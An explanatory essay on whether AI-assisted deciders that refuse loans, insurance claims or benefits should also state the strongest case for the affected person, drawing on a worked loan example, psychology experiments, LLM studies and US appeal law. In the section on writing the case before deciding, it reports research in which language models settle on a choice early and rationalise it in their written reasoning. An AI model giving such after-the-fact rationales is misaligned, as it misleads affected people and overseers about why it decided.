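# Should an AI that decides against someone also state the best case in their favour?

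## What people are told when an AI decides against them

An adverse decision refuses, removes or reduces something a person wanted or had, such as a loan, an insurance payment, a welfare benefit or a job. The organisation that makes it often owes the person some explanation, and many organisations now use artificial intelligence to make the decision, write the explanation, or both. People disagree about what the explanation should contain. Some think it should include the strongest argument for deciding the other way. Others think it need only name a change that would have altered the result. Still others want only the actual reasons, or would have somebody else argue for the person.

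Here, "decider" means the AI system together with the organisation that uses it, and "affected person" means the person the decision is about. "Decider" covers both because software and staff often share the work, and how they divide it varies by field.

### Who decides, the software or a person

The best-documented cases are in US health insurance. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an issue brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 states, in which 84% of those responding use AI or machine learning. The uses include prior authorisation, where an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay, and programmes for managing chronic disease, so 84% is not the share of insurers that use AI to refuse claims. KFF also reports that AI systems help insurers sort and decide claims, often with no human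 involved. Patients have brought class actions over denials by algorithm, arguing that nobody assessed their cases individually and that the insurers hid the algorithms and the data behind them. The cases were still in the courts in May 2026.

Legislators have mostly responded by requiring a human to make or review the refusal. Four states passed bills in 2025 against the use of AI to deny care on medical grounds, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's requires a health care provider to review a request independently before the insurer denies it. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to refuse on grounds of medical necessity. These laws may not protect most workers with insurance through an employer, because their employers fund the plans themselves and KFF expects that federal law would override state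 AI rules for those plans.

The federal government has adopted the same division of labour in Medicare, its insurance programme mainly for older people. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has sent requests for a short list of procedures in six states to private technology companies for review. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services runs the pilot, and its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a human clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal.

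That rule settles who answers for a refusal but does not affect what the patient reads, as the pilot's first months showed. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reported on letters that the agency sent to four of the six contractors between January and March, which were released through a public-records lawsuit. One contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them 23 days old, when the limit was three days. Another had sent no determination letters to providers or patients. Providers complained that a third was issuing blank or incomplete ones. Two of the companies replied, blaming most of the problems on a rushed start, and one said that its faults were technical and had not affected the clinical review. Hanson adds that the agency's letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. But if the complaints were right, some decisions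 went out without usable reasons.

Software handles more of the process in consumer credit, including some of the writing. Upstart (2026), which connects borrowers with more than 100 American banks and credit unions, says over 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention on its own side. This figure covers only loans, so it doesn't show how often a person looks at an application before a lender refuses it. US lending rules require lenders to give reasons for a refusal in an "adverse action notice", and Upstart's *Fair lending* page presents the company's method of explaining its models as a way to generate these notices. Hoopes, in an earlier comment for the company to the US standards agency NIST, wrote more directly that it uses AI systems to issue them. A refused borrower may therefore get both the decision and the reasons from software. In Britain, according to techUK's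 *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024), 55% of the uses of AI that financial firms reported to their regulators involved automated decision-making. This is only a rough measure for credit refusals, because it covers every kind of use and the survey is two years old.

### Four texts for one refused loan

A refusal can contain the principal reasons for it, a counterfactual explanation, the best case for the person, and notice of how to contest. An invented loan application makes the differences plain. A lender scores applicants with this formula, in which income and debt are in thousands:

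Score = 0.04 × income + 0.10 × years in job − 0.05 × debt − 0.80 × missed payments

Approval needs a score of at least 0.5. The applicant earns 40,000 a year, has spent two years in the job, owes 12,000 and has missed one payment. The score is 1.6 + 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant's file also contains a hospital letter showing that the payment fell due while the applicant was a patient there. The formula has no term for letters, so the letter does not affect the score.

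| Factor | Applicant's value | Effect on the score | Value that would bring approval, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | +1.6 | 42.5 |
| Years in job | 2 | +0.2 | 3 |
| Debt (thousands) | 12 | −0.6 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |

Principal reasons are the few factors that counted most against the person, as listed in a refusal notice. Two terms pull this applicant's score down, so the notice could read:

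> We have declined your application. The main reasons are a missed payment on your credit record and the amount you already owe.

This is accurate and short, but the applicant cannot tell from it how narrow the shortfall was, or that the missed payment alone made the difference between 0.4 and a comfortable approval.

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what change in the person's facts would have produced the other result:

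> We have declined your application. We would have approved it if you earned 2,500 more a year.

A counterfactual explanation is a kind of contrastive explanation, which explains why a system gave one result rather than another. Software typically finds the change by running the model on altered versions of the applicant's facts. Researchers judge the explanation partly by its validity and minimality. It is valid if the change flips the decision when the system runs again, and here it does, since an income of 42,500 brings the score to exactly 0.5. It is minimal if no smaller change would flip the decision, which is harder to judge even for a formula with four terms. No smaller rise in income would be enough, but owing 2,000 less would also bring approval, and so would one more year in the job. Which of these three changes is smallest depends on how one weighs earnings against debt, and money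 against time.

The best case is the strongest argument, true to the record, for deciding in the affected person's favour:

> We have declined your application because of a missed payment and the amount you already owe. The strongest argument for approving it is that the missed payment should not count. A letter on your file shows that you were in hospital when the payment was due, so missing it is poor evidence of whether you will repay this loan. Without the missed payment, your score would be 1.2, and we approve applications that score 0.5 or more.

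The figure of 1.2 could equally appear in a counterfactual explanation, such as "we would have approved your application if you had not missed a payment." The arithmetic is the same, but the counterfactual is a claim about what the system would have done with different facts, while the best case is a claim about what the decider should have done with the facts it had. The best case also needs a reason that the formula cannot take into account, which here is the hospital stay.

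A best case is also more than a favourable finding, which is a point of fact or law that the decider accepts in the person's favour while still refusing the claim. A lender that writes only "we accept that you were in hospital" has made a favourable finding. To state the best case, it would have to argue from that finding to approval. The words "true to the record" limit what the argument can claim. Without the hospital letter, the most anyone could honestly say for this applicant might be that the score fell short by only 0.1. Some files support only a weak best case, so a decider that had to write one for every refusal would sometimes have little to write.

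Notice of how to contest gives the route to a review and leaves the merits alone:

> If you think this decision is wrong, you can ask for a person to review it by writing to our lending review team within 30 days. You can enclose any documents you want the reviewer to read. We will answer in writing within three weeks.

Official guidance already asks for some of these texts. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, sorts explanations of AI decisions into six types. The "rationale" type gives the reasons for the result in plain language. The "responsibility" type includes whom to contact for a human review, how long it will take and what the reviewer will consider. The other four cover data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. None of the six is an argument for the opposite result. The closest is the data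 explanation, which lets people object that the decider left out information they think relevant. Our applicant could use it to object about the hospital letter, but would first have to notice that it was missing from the list of inputs and see why that mattered.

### Recourse and contesting

Recourse means the actions a person can take to get a different result next time. Contesting means arguing that a decision was wrong and that the decider should change it. The ICO makes much the same distinction when it explains the purpose of giving reasons. It says people can use the reasons to challenge the decision if they think the reasoning is flawed, or to change their behaviour in the hope of a better result in future if they think it is sound.

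The loan applicant can pursue recourse or contest the decision. Recourse means earning another 2,500 a year and applying again. Until then the refusal stands, and the missed payment lowers the score by 0.8 in every later application to the same lender for as long as it stays on the record. The applicant has also tacitly conceded that the lender was right to count it. Contesting requires no extra income. The letter goes to a reviewer, and if the reviewer agrees that the payment should not count, the score is 1.2 and the loan goes ahead. If the reviewer disagrees, the applicant has lost a few weeks and still needs the 2,500.

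A text that works well for recourse can be nearly useless for contesting a decision, and vice versa. "Earn 2,500 more" is a clear instruction for recourse, but it doesn't suggest that the decision might be wrong unless the applicant already earns 42,500 and can see that the lender has the wrong figure. The best case helps with contesting but does little for recourse, since the applicant can't go back and make the missed payment on time. Principal reasons give some help with both, because they name the missed payment, and an applicant who remembers the hospital stay may work out the argument for contesting. A notice of how to contest explains the procedure but gives the applicant no arguments to use.

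Real procedures sometimes blur the distinction between recourse and contesting a decision. In the WISeR pilot, CMS lets a doctor resubmit a refused request any number of times, with fuller documents, and discuss it with a reviewer before the final determination. The right to appeal applies only later, once a claim has been denied. A resubmission that adds a missing scan is a new attempt, as in recourse. Yet nothing about the patient has changed, and the doctor is arguing that the treatment was necessary all along, as someone contesting the refusal would. The useful test is whether the person has to maintain that the decision was wrong on the facts and standards the decider used, which contesting requires and recourse does not.

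### Four views and what divides them

A lender could put all four texts into one letter, but people disagree about which of them a decider owes and who should write them. Some want the decision to state the best case, arguing that the decider has the whole file and that the person is entitled to see the strongest argument against the refusal. Others think a counterfactual explanation is enough. They argue that people mostly want to know what would have changed the result, and that a lender can tell them without disclosing how its model works. A third group would give only the actual reasons, arguing that a refusal should report what produced it and that anything more invites the reader to believe the decider weighed things it never looked at. A fourth group argues that whoever refused a claim should not also write the case for it, and would leave that to an adviser, an advocate or a separate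 AI system. KFF describes AI tools already available to patients that draft appeal letters from medical records, plan documents and clinical guidelines.

One of the three questions that divide these views is whether an AI's explanation matches how it decided, a property known as faithfulness. Anyone can check this when the score comes from a formula with four terms. The principal reasons in the loan letter match how the score was calculated. The best case may be a good argument, but it doesn't describe how the refusal came about, because it rests on a document that played no part in the score. When a system's workings are harder to inspect, even the principal reasons are open to doubt.

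The decider may also be able to write the explanation to suit itself. The lender mentioned income when it could have mentioned debt, and it could just as easily have picked whichever change was least likely to bring the applicant back. Some deciders may have money at stake. WISeR contractors earn a percentage of the savings from their reviews, though CMS audits their decisions and withholds or takes back the payment when a patient wins on appeal.

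The last question is whether the explanation helps the person who receives it. An applicant on a fixed salary can't act on "earn 2,500 more", but could make good use of the paragraph about the hospital letter if a reviewer is allowed to set the score aside.

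## The view that the decision should state the best case for the person

Supporters of this view want every refusal to state the best case for the person. In the loan example, the lender could still refuse, but it would have to write the paragraph about the hospital letter. Supporters argue that a decider owes people a justification that addresses the points in their favour, and that people need to know which grounds for appeal are most likely to succeed. They also expect that a decider who has to write the argument will sometimes find that it is right and change the decision. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested versions of this prediction.

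### Description and justification

A description of a decision reports what produced it, while a justification gives grounds for thinking it was right. "A missed payment lowered your score by 0.8" is a description, and it would be true even if missed payments did not help predict who repays. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that research on explaining AI has concentrated on descriptions, but people affected by a decision need justifications too. People tend to see an automated system as carrying out the intentions of the institution behind it, so they ask whether the institution was right to treat them this way. Kolářová and Schmude add that even when a human official decides, people rarely care about the exact mental process and want to know whether the official can defend the choice.

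Kolářová and Schmude think a good justification should include several points of view and invite opposition, and they suggest lists of arguments for and against as one format. Their example is a system for rating jobseekers' prospects, which the Austrian employment agency planned to use before the deployment stopped in 2020. A sample sheet for jobseekers lists points on both sides of the question of whether a wrong rating could harm them.

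That sheet describes the system, so it would be the same for every jobseeker. The best case is about one person's file, so the view needs a further step, and the loan example suggests why that step is reasonable. A lender can defend counting missed payments in general, because people who have missed payments before are more likely to miss them again. The hospital letter is a reason to doubt that this is true of this applicant, so a lender that defends only the general policy hasn't yet justified refusing this applicant.

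Supporters of this view can argue that a reason justifies a refusal only if it outweighs the reasons against refusing, and that the reader can't judge this from one side alone. Critics could object that a lender need only give its own reasons for a refusal, without also making the applicant's argument. The supporters' argument is strongest where the decider uses judgement, as an insurer does in deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary. It is much weaker where a fixed rule settles the matter, because there is nothing to weigh when, for example, a benefit is only for people under 25 and the applicant is 40.

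Kolářová and Schmude also want descriptions of how the system works, because without that evidence an institution can tune its justifications to satisfy readers while the system discriminates. They expect justifications to help people who share the institution's aims accept unfavourable decisions. Institutions will like that, but it isn't always good for the affected person. A persuasive argument for the applicant, followed by a persuasive answer to it, might discourage an appeal that would have succeeded.

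### Where to press an appeal

An applicant who is told only the principal reasons might spend the whole appeal on the debt, where the lender's figure is correct, and never mention the hospital. A best case would show the applicant where the refusal is weakest. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025), which proposes using language models to challenge explanations of AI decisions, adds that smooth, one-sided explanations encourage people to accept a decision passively, even when it is wrong.

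An explanation of why the best case failed can be as useful to the applicant as the case itself. If a lender writes that it counts every missed payment, whatever the cause, the applicant knows that their objection is to the policy, and that a complaint to a regulator may do more than an internal review. Kolářová and Schmude similarly say that justifications help people choose between courts and other channels.

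The decider may still pick the wrong argument. For example, the lender might not know that the debt figure includes a credit card the applicant has closed. An applicant who trusted the letter could drop this better point in favour of the one the lender supplied. The lender should therefore present its argument as the strongest one the file supports, and acknowledge that the applicant may know facts the file lacks.

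### When the decider argues against itself

The claim that writing the case can correct the decision draws on a finding about human judgement. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that many biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Their two experiments, with 150 participants in all, examined how people take in new evidence on a social issue and how they test an impression of somebody's personality. The researchers prompted some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that brought it to mind. This corrected the bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

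The comparison with "be fair" suggests that, in rules about refusals, a duty to set out the case for approval would do more than a general duty of impartiality. But the participants only had to think about the opposite, not write the strongest argument for it, and they were not ruling on anyone's claim.

In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. They found that experts in a real-world setting were less influenced by the number when they listed arguments against it. A clerk who sees a score of 0.4 on a loan file is in a similar position, and so is a clinician who has to confirm a refusal that software has recommended.

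In both studies, the people making the judgement also did the arguing, as this view requires. The studies give fair support to a rule that human reviewers should write the case for the applicant before signing a refusal. They support the same rule for a language model only by analogy, because nobody has shown that its errors have the same cause as human errors.

### When someone else supplies the argument

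Most of the experiments that involve AI have a different arrangement, in which the opposing case comes from another source and the decider reads it. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant saw the same 20 reviews with the same predictions from an AI model, which was wrong on eight of them. The 178 participants were divided among four versions:

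- the prediction alone;
- the prediction, with highlighted words that supported it;
- the same, followed by a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that;
- the prediction, with highlighted words for and against it, all from the first model.

The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the eight wrong predictions that a participant followed. It was significantly lower among people who saw the second model's dissent than among people who saw only the supporting words, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions. A separate group of 45 people without AI help got 61% of the reviews right, about the same as the participants who had it.

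The dissent seems mainly to have cancelled the first model's influence. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the unaided group's agreement with the model was 0.12. One-sided explanations raised this to 0.34, and adding the dissent brought it back to roughly the unaided level. Participants then copied fewer of the model's mistakes but didn't get noticeably more reviews right, so they probably also rejected more of its correct answers. This did little harm here because the researchers had picked difficult reviews on which the model was only 60% accurate, but it could do more harm with a better model.

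The version in which one model highlighted the words for and against its own prediction is the closest to a lender that sets out both sides of its decision. People who saw it followed wrong predictions significantly more often than people who saw a second model disagree. Evidence on both sides did less to stop people following wrong predictions when it all came from a source that had already reached a conclusion.

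Psychologists have found something similar in groups of people. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who really disagreed with devil's advocates, who argue against the prevailing view because the group has assigned them to. The study varied whether the group knew the advocate's own opinion and, if so, whether it matched the assigned position. Groups produced more and better solutions when the dissent was real. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes a related experiment on a compensation case, in which participants read identical preprogrammed arguments and only the dissenter's sincerity varied. The devil's advocate tended to prompt thoughts that reinforced the participants' first opinion, so the wording of the arguments can't be the whole explanation. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that one can't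 argue with somebody who is pretending.

When a lender refuses a loan and then states the best case for the applicant, that case is plainly assigned advocacy. These results are a reason to doubt that it would make a colleague who reads it reconsider the decision. They are weaker evidence about its effect on the writer, because Nemeth and colleagues measured the effect on the rest of the group.

Using a language model to argue against a group might avoid part of the problem, since no member has to risk becoming unpopular. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with 350 people in 120 groups. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with the help of an AI model's recommendation. Some groups also had a devil's advocate based on GPT-3.5, which challenged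 either the recommendation or the majority's view. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part in the discussion throughout.

Only the advocate that challenged the recommendation and kept responding raised accuracy significantly. That result was barely significant (p = 0.047), and it was one of four comparisons with groups that had no advocate. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with fewer prior offences out of the recommendation model's training data, so the model did worst on them. The advocate helped mainly with the other defendants, whose recommendations needed less correcting. A paragraph in a refusal letter is also more like the three opening criticisms, which did not significantly improve accuracy.

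*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) put a language model in the same role in groups with senior and junior members. One junior participant felt less alone in disagreeing. But the effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior participant doubted that it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvement. In the experiment, 138 groups of three chose the best of three job candidates, and each member held some information that the others lacked. A GPT-5 facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when a group agreed too quickly. Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 when it wrote to the whole group and 26 of 46 when it wrote to each member privately.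 The facilitator provided all three kinds of help together, so the experiment doesn't show how much playing devil's advocate contributed. It also had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could tell a group to look again but couldn't argue from the record, which stating the best case requires.

Together, these experiments support a modest version of the claim. Arguing against one's own view reduces some human biases, and a real second opinion makes people defer less to an AI. There is little evidence that either produces more correct decisions, and none of the experiments had an AI write the case against its own refusal.

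### Taking the case from a model that disagrees

Dissenting explanations can also provide a best case. Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant, and a second model trained on the same data approves them. Reingold and colleagues call the explanation of the second model's approval a dissenting explanation of the first model's refusal. This explanation is worth reading only if the second model is about as accurate as the first.

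In the loan example, a second formula might predict repayment equally well but subtract 0.50 for a missed payment instead of 0.80. The applicant's score would then be 1.6 + 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is enough for approval. The lender could write that an equally accurate formula would approve the loan because it gives one missed payment less weight than the applicant's income. The applicant would learn that the refusal depended on the lender's choice of formula.

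Two accurate models often agree, though. When there are only two possible answers, one model must be wrong whenever they disagree, so they can't disagree more often than their error rates added together. In the hotel experiment, the models were 87% and 79% accurate, so they could disagree on at most 34% of reviews. They disagreed on 10%. If a lender's models behaved the same way, most refused applicants would have no disagreeing model to supply the case in their favour.

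Reingold and colleagues therefore tried to create disagreement between models. They trained a second model with a penalty for matching the first, which raised disagreement from 8.7% to 16.6% but cut the second model's accuracy from 88.9% to 80.7%. They also tried retraining a neural network on a single case until its answer flipped. This worked within 20 rounds for roughly 80% of cases, and accuracy on other reviews stayed at about 88%.

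The second technique could supply a best case for almost anyone, which is also its weakness. If the lender trains a model on the applicant's own file until the model approves the loan, that approval is no evidence that the applicant should have it. The approval is much closer to assigned devil's advocacy than to real dissent. When a good model disagrees without being trained to, the applicant can infer from the disagreement that the decision was close.

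A second model can weigh the same inputs differently, but it can't make an argument from the hospital letter, which neither formula reads.

### Building the case from a graph of arguments

The other method starts from arguments, so it can include the letter. In an argument graph, each argument has a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is on its own, and links show which arguments support or attack which others. A formula then calculates how strong each argument is after accounting for the arguments that support or attack it. The following example uses invented scores and a standard formula called DF-QuAD, as set out in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025).

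"Approve the loan" starts at 0.5, and the lender approves if it ends at 0.5 or more. The applicant's income supports approval (0.5). The existing debt attacks it (0.2), and so does the missed payment (0.8). To find the balance, subtract each attacker's strength from 1 and multiply the results, then do the same for the supporters and take the second figure from the first:

Balance = (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.2) − (1 − 0.5) = 0.16 − 0.50 = −0.34

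A negative balance lowers the base score by that proportion, so "approve" falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.34) = 0.33 and the lender refuses. A positive balance would have raised the score by the same proportion of the gap between it and 1.

Adding the hospital stay (0.9), which attacks the missed payment as a sign of risk, lowers the missed payment's strength to 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08. The balance becomes 0.92 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.236, and "approve" rises to 0.62. To refuse now, the lender needs to answer the hospital argument. It could say that the bill arrived three weeks before the stay, so the applicant could have paid it earlier. If that reply has a score of 0.5, it halves the strength of the hospital argument and the refusal stands.

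| Arguments in the graph | Hospital stay | Missed payment | "Approve the loan" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt and missed payment | Absent | 0.80 | 0.33 | Refuse |
| Hospital stay added | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.62 | Approve |
| Lender's reply added | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 | Refuse |

The lender can use the graph to find the best case. Removing the hospital stay lowers "approve" from 0.62 to 0.33, while removing the income lowers it to 0.37, so the hospital stay matters more and should lead the paragraph. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) extends this removal test to the gap between two options, which suits the question "why refuse rather than approve?" Of the three measures of an argument's influence it studies, only removal guarantees that taking out an argument with a positive influence will narrow the gap.

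The graph also shows the applicant what to challenge. The refusal depends on the lender's reply, and if the reply's score fell below about 0.41, the application would be approved. An applicant who could show that the bill went to an old address would have a good chance of winning the appeal.

*Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (Fan and Toni, 2022) presents such reasoning as a dispute. In one example, a fictional proponent recommends investing in bonds, an opponent questions whether bonds are stable and low-risk, and the proponent shows that they are. A position is acceptable only if it is consistent and can defend itself against every attack. When a lender refuses a loan, the opponent's arguments are the best case for the applicant, and a lender that ignored the hospital letter would leave an attack unanswered.

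Someone has to find and score the arguments, and the result depends heavily on those scores. A language model can do some of this work. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes ArgEval, a system that uses policy documents to build a general argument graph for each possible decision and then applies it to individual cases. People can contest the general graph as well as a single result. If the lender accepted that missed payments during a hospital stay should count for less, the correction would carry over to later applicants.

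All this works best when the lender uses the graph to make the decision, because the best case is then part of how it decides. If the lender still decides with its formula and draws a graph afterwards, the hospital argument cannot have affected the result.

### Writing the case before deciding

One objection is that an AI that has already refused an applicant will produce only a token argument in their favour. It could say that a steady income "may indicate some ability to repay" and leave out the hospital letter. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes research that found a similar problem in people. Those assigned as devil's advocates struggled to argue for things they did not believe, and offered superficial counterarguments.

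Language models have a related weakness, which is that they can settle on a choice before they write out their reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards the other choice, it switched in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model often rationalised the new choice in its written reasoning. Such a model could probably write a fluent case for the applicant, but the fluency would not show that it had reconsidered its decision.

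Supporters reply that the decider should write the case first, setting out the strongest argument for approval before it has a score or a verdict to defend. Then it would decide, and if it refused, it would have to say why the argument failed. It would have to give a reason the applicant can check and dispute, such as "The bill arrived three weeks before you went into hospital", rather than just saying "We have considered your hospital letter". Some legal duties on human deciders work in a similar way. However, having to answer the argument gives the decider a reason to choose one that is easy to answer, so the requirement doesn't protect against a deliberately weak case.

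The order of the best case and the verdict is likely to matter, because most language models write from left to right, so a verdict at the start can't depend on reasoning that comes after it. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a prompt that took a model through structured steps on a reasoning puzzle stopped helping when the model had to state its conclusion first.

A more direct comparison gave smaller and mixed results. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) had three models check factual claims and write the verdict either before or after the justification:

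| Model | Accuracy with verdict first | Accuracy with justification first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

LLaDA fills in the whole text over several passes rather than writing from left to right, and its verdict was fixed in the first few passes whichever order the prompt asked for. Making it reason for longer lowered its accuracy, to 73.8% at the longest setting. The researchers suggest that the task was simple enough for the model to answer without much reasoning. Many refusals are less simple, but the result is a reason not to assume that more reasoning before the verdict always helps.

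Writing the case before making the decision probably matters most when the decision is close. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when models had a strong prior belief about a question, they mostly gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. Writing the case first might therefore help an applicant who scores 0.4 where 0.5 is needed, but it might not help someone the model confidently misjudges.

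A lender might worry that a paragraph in the applicant's favour would tip the model towards approval just by being there. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which used models as judges, gives some reassurance that extra arguments are not enough to win by themselves. The side with more arguments won 54.2% of the time with one version of GPT-5 nano, 52.0% with a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and 45.5% with a version of GPT-5.1.

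None of these tests had a model argue for the result it was inclined to reject and then decide. A lender or insurer could run that test on a mix of old refusals that reviewers later overturned or upheld. For each file, the model would write the best case for the person before deciding, after deciding or not at all. If writing it first works as supporters hope, the model should reverse more of the wrong refusals without reversing many of the sound ones.

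## Legal duties to set out the other side's case

Some people already have a legal duty to write down points that count against their own conclusion. They include American defence lawyers, officials who decide veterans' benefits, administrators of disability plans, and lawyers who appear before a judge without an opponent. Judges and officials who reject an argument often have to explain why. People who think an AI should have to state the best case can cite these duties as precedents, but some cover only facts, and others cover only arguments that the losing side has raised.

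### The lawyer who thinks an appeal is hopeless

The closest precedent comes from American criminal appeals. Charlie Anders, convicted of possessing marijuana, asked a California appeal court for a lawyer. The lawyer it appointed studied the record, spoke to Anders and told the court in a letter that he would not file a brief because the appeal had no merit. The court refused to appoint anyone else, so Anders argued the appeal himself and lost. In *Anders v. California* (1967), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the letter was not enough.

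The majority said that a lawyer who finds an appeal "wholly frivolous" can instead ask to withdraw, but must send the court a brief on anything in the record that might arguably support the appeal. The client gets a copy and time to add points. The court then examines the whole proceedings for itself. It can dismiss the appeal if it agrees with the lawyer, but if it finds an arguable point, it must give the client a lawyer to argue that point before deciding the appeal.

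The majority expected this brief to give the client a starting point and to give the court references to the record and the law to guide its own review. Anders, who wrote his own brief without a lawyer, listed several errors but missed the judge's and prosecutor's comments to the jury on his failure to testify, which the Supreme Court later declared unconstitutional. Justice Stewart, who dissented, pointed out that such comments were an established practice when Anders appealed, so a lawyer might not have raised them either.

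Wisconsin also required lawyers to discuss why each point lacked merit, according to the history of these cases in *Make Way for the ABA* (Duggan and Moeller, 2001). In *McCoy v. Court of Appeals of Wisconsin* (1988), a lawyer gave four arguments for overturning a conviction and stated in the same brief that the appeal was frivolous, but refused to explain why the arguments failed. The Supreme Court called the brief "schizophrenic" but upheld Wisconsin's rule. It reasoned that a lawyer who has to explain why an argument fails may discover that it has merit. The dissenters objected that the rule turned the client's lawyer into a helper of the court, with "advocacy [...] so damning that the prosecutor never responds".

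Wisconsin's format closely resembles the refusal that supporters of stating the best case want, with the argument for approval followed by the reason it failed. The drawback, which the dissent identifies, is that anyone who reviews the refusal will read the argument together with a ready-made answer to it.

Another case from 1988, *Penson v. Ohio*, decided what happens when a lawyer files no such brief. Penson's lawyer certified that the appeal had no merit, and the Ohio court let the lawyer withdraw. The court then found several arguable claims itself, and a plain error on one count, but still gave Penson no new lawyer. Ohio argued that he had lost nothing, because the court had already considered similar arguments from his co-defendants. As Duggan and Moeller recount, the Supreme Court sent the case back without requiring Penson to prove that a lawyer would have changed the result. Requiring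 that proof would make the right useless, because a court would say the missing lawyer had made no difference whether it saw no error in the record or found one and corrected it.

### Whether the best case contradicts the decision

Justice Stewart's main objection in *Anders* was that if the record contained arguable points, the appeal would not be frivolous and the lawyer would not have asked to withdraw. One could object in the same way to stating the case for a refused loan. If the argument for approval is good, the lender should approve the loan, and if it is bad, the lender has no reason to write it down. Stewart also thought the rule made sense only on the "cynical assumption" that courts could not trust appointed lawyers who said a case was hopeless.

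Lawyers kept complaining about the procedure for decades. In *Smith v. Robbins* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged the criticism that *Anders* used "arguable" in two senses, since an appeal could apparently contain arguable issues and still be wholly frivolous. Lawyers also faced an ethical problem, because they must not put frivolous arguments to a court and perhaps should not call their own client's claims frivolous. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the *Anders* brief was only one acceptable method and that states could adopt others if they adequately protected the right to a lawyer on appeal.

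California had adopted one, called the *Wende* procedure. The lawyer summarises the history of the case with references to the record, takes no position on its merits and offers to write about any issue the court chooses. The court must then read the entire record. Since Robbins's lawyer had followed this procedure, Robbins had to show that the lawyer should have filed a full brief and that the lack of one had harmed his appeal. Penson had not had to prove harm.

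Stewart's objection is strong in these cases because a single arguable point is enough to change what happens next. Most refusals involve a different kind of test. When a decider weighs reasons against each other, an argument can have real force and still lose. In the graph of arguments for the loan, the hospital argument kept some of its strength after the lender answered it, and approval fell just short. A lender could set out this argument and refuse the loan without contradicting itself, since it would be reporting a close decision. A decider could also acknowledge that a person meets two of a claim's three requirements and consistently refuse the claim.

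The objection still applies where a fixed rule settles the matter. A best case there would be padding, so the decider would need to be free to write that the file supports no argument for approval. But unless somebody looked at the file again, a decider could use that statement as freely as Anders's lawyer used his letter.

The dissenters in *Robbins* answered the complaint about distrust. Justice Stevens recalled that writing out the reasons for an initial opinion had often led him to a conclusion he had not seen before. That is one judge's experience, but it is consistent with Lord and colleagues' finding that considering the opposite reduces bias more than trying to be fair. Justice Souter argued that when a lawyer only says that an appeal is hopeless, nobody can tell whether the lawyer looked for arguments on the client's side. The prosecution has no reason to question the statement.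 A brief keeps the lawyer alert and gives the court something specific to check.

Souter cited 13 retired Californian judges who had told the Court how the alternative worked in practice. An appeal court typically gave the record to a staff attorney, who wrote a memo on the possible issues and presented it to the court's judges. The retired judges warned that the review might be more perfunctory without guidance from the appellant's lawyer.

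Souter's argument is weaker when software writes the brief. A lawyer can hardly write a good brief without reading the record closely, so the brief is evidence that the lawyer searched it. A language model can produce a plausible brief after a poor search, with very little computation. A reviewer would need to check whether the brief used the strongest material in the file.

### Findings in the claimant's favour

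American law requires the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to state its findings in a claimant's favour, but not to make the best case for the claimant. Until a 2017 Act changed the rules, the VA had to give only its reasons and a summary of the evidence when it denied a benefit. Section 5104 of title 38 of the U.S. Code, *Decisions and notices of decisions* (2017), now requires every notice, including one that grants a benefit, to cover the issues, the evidence, the law, how to obtain the evidence, and the findings in the claimant's favour. If the VA denies the claim, the notice must also identify the elements the claimant failed to satisfy. Where applicable, it must give the criteria for recognising that military service caused a condition or for paying compensation at the next level.

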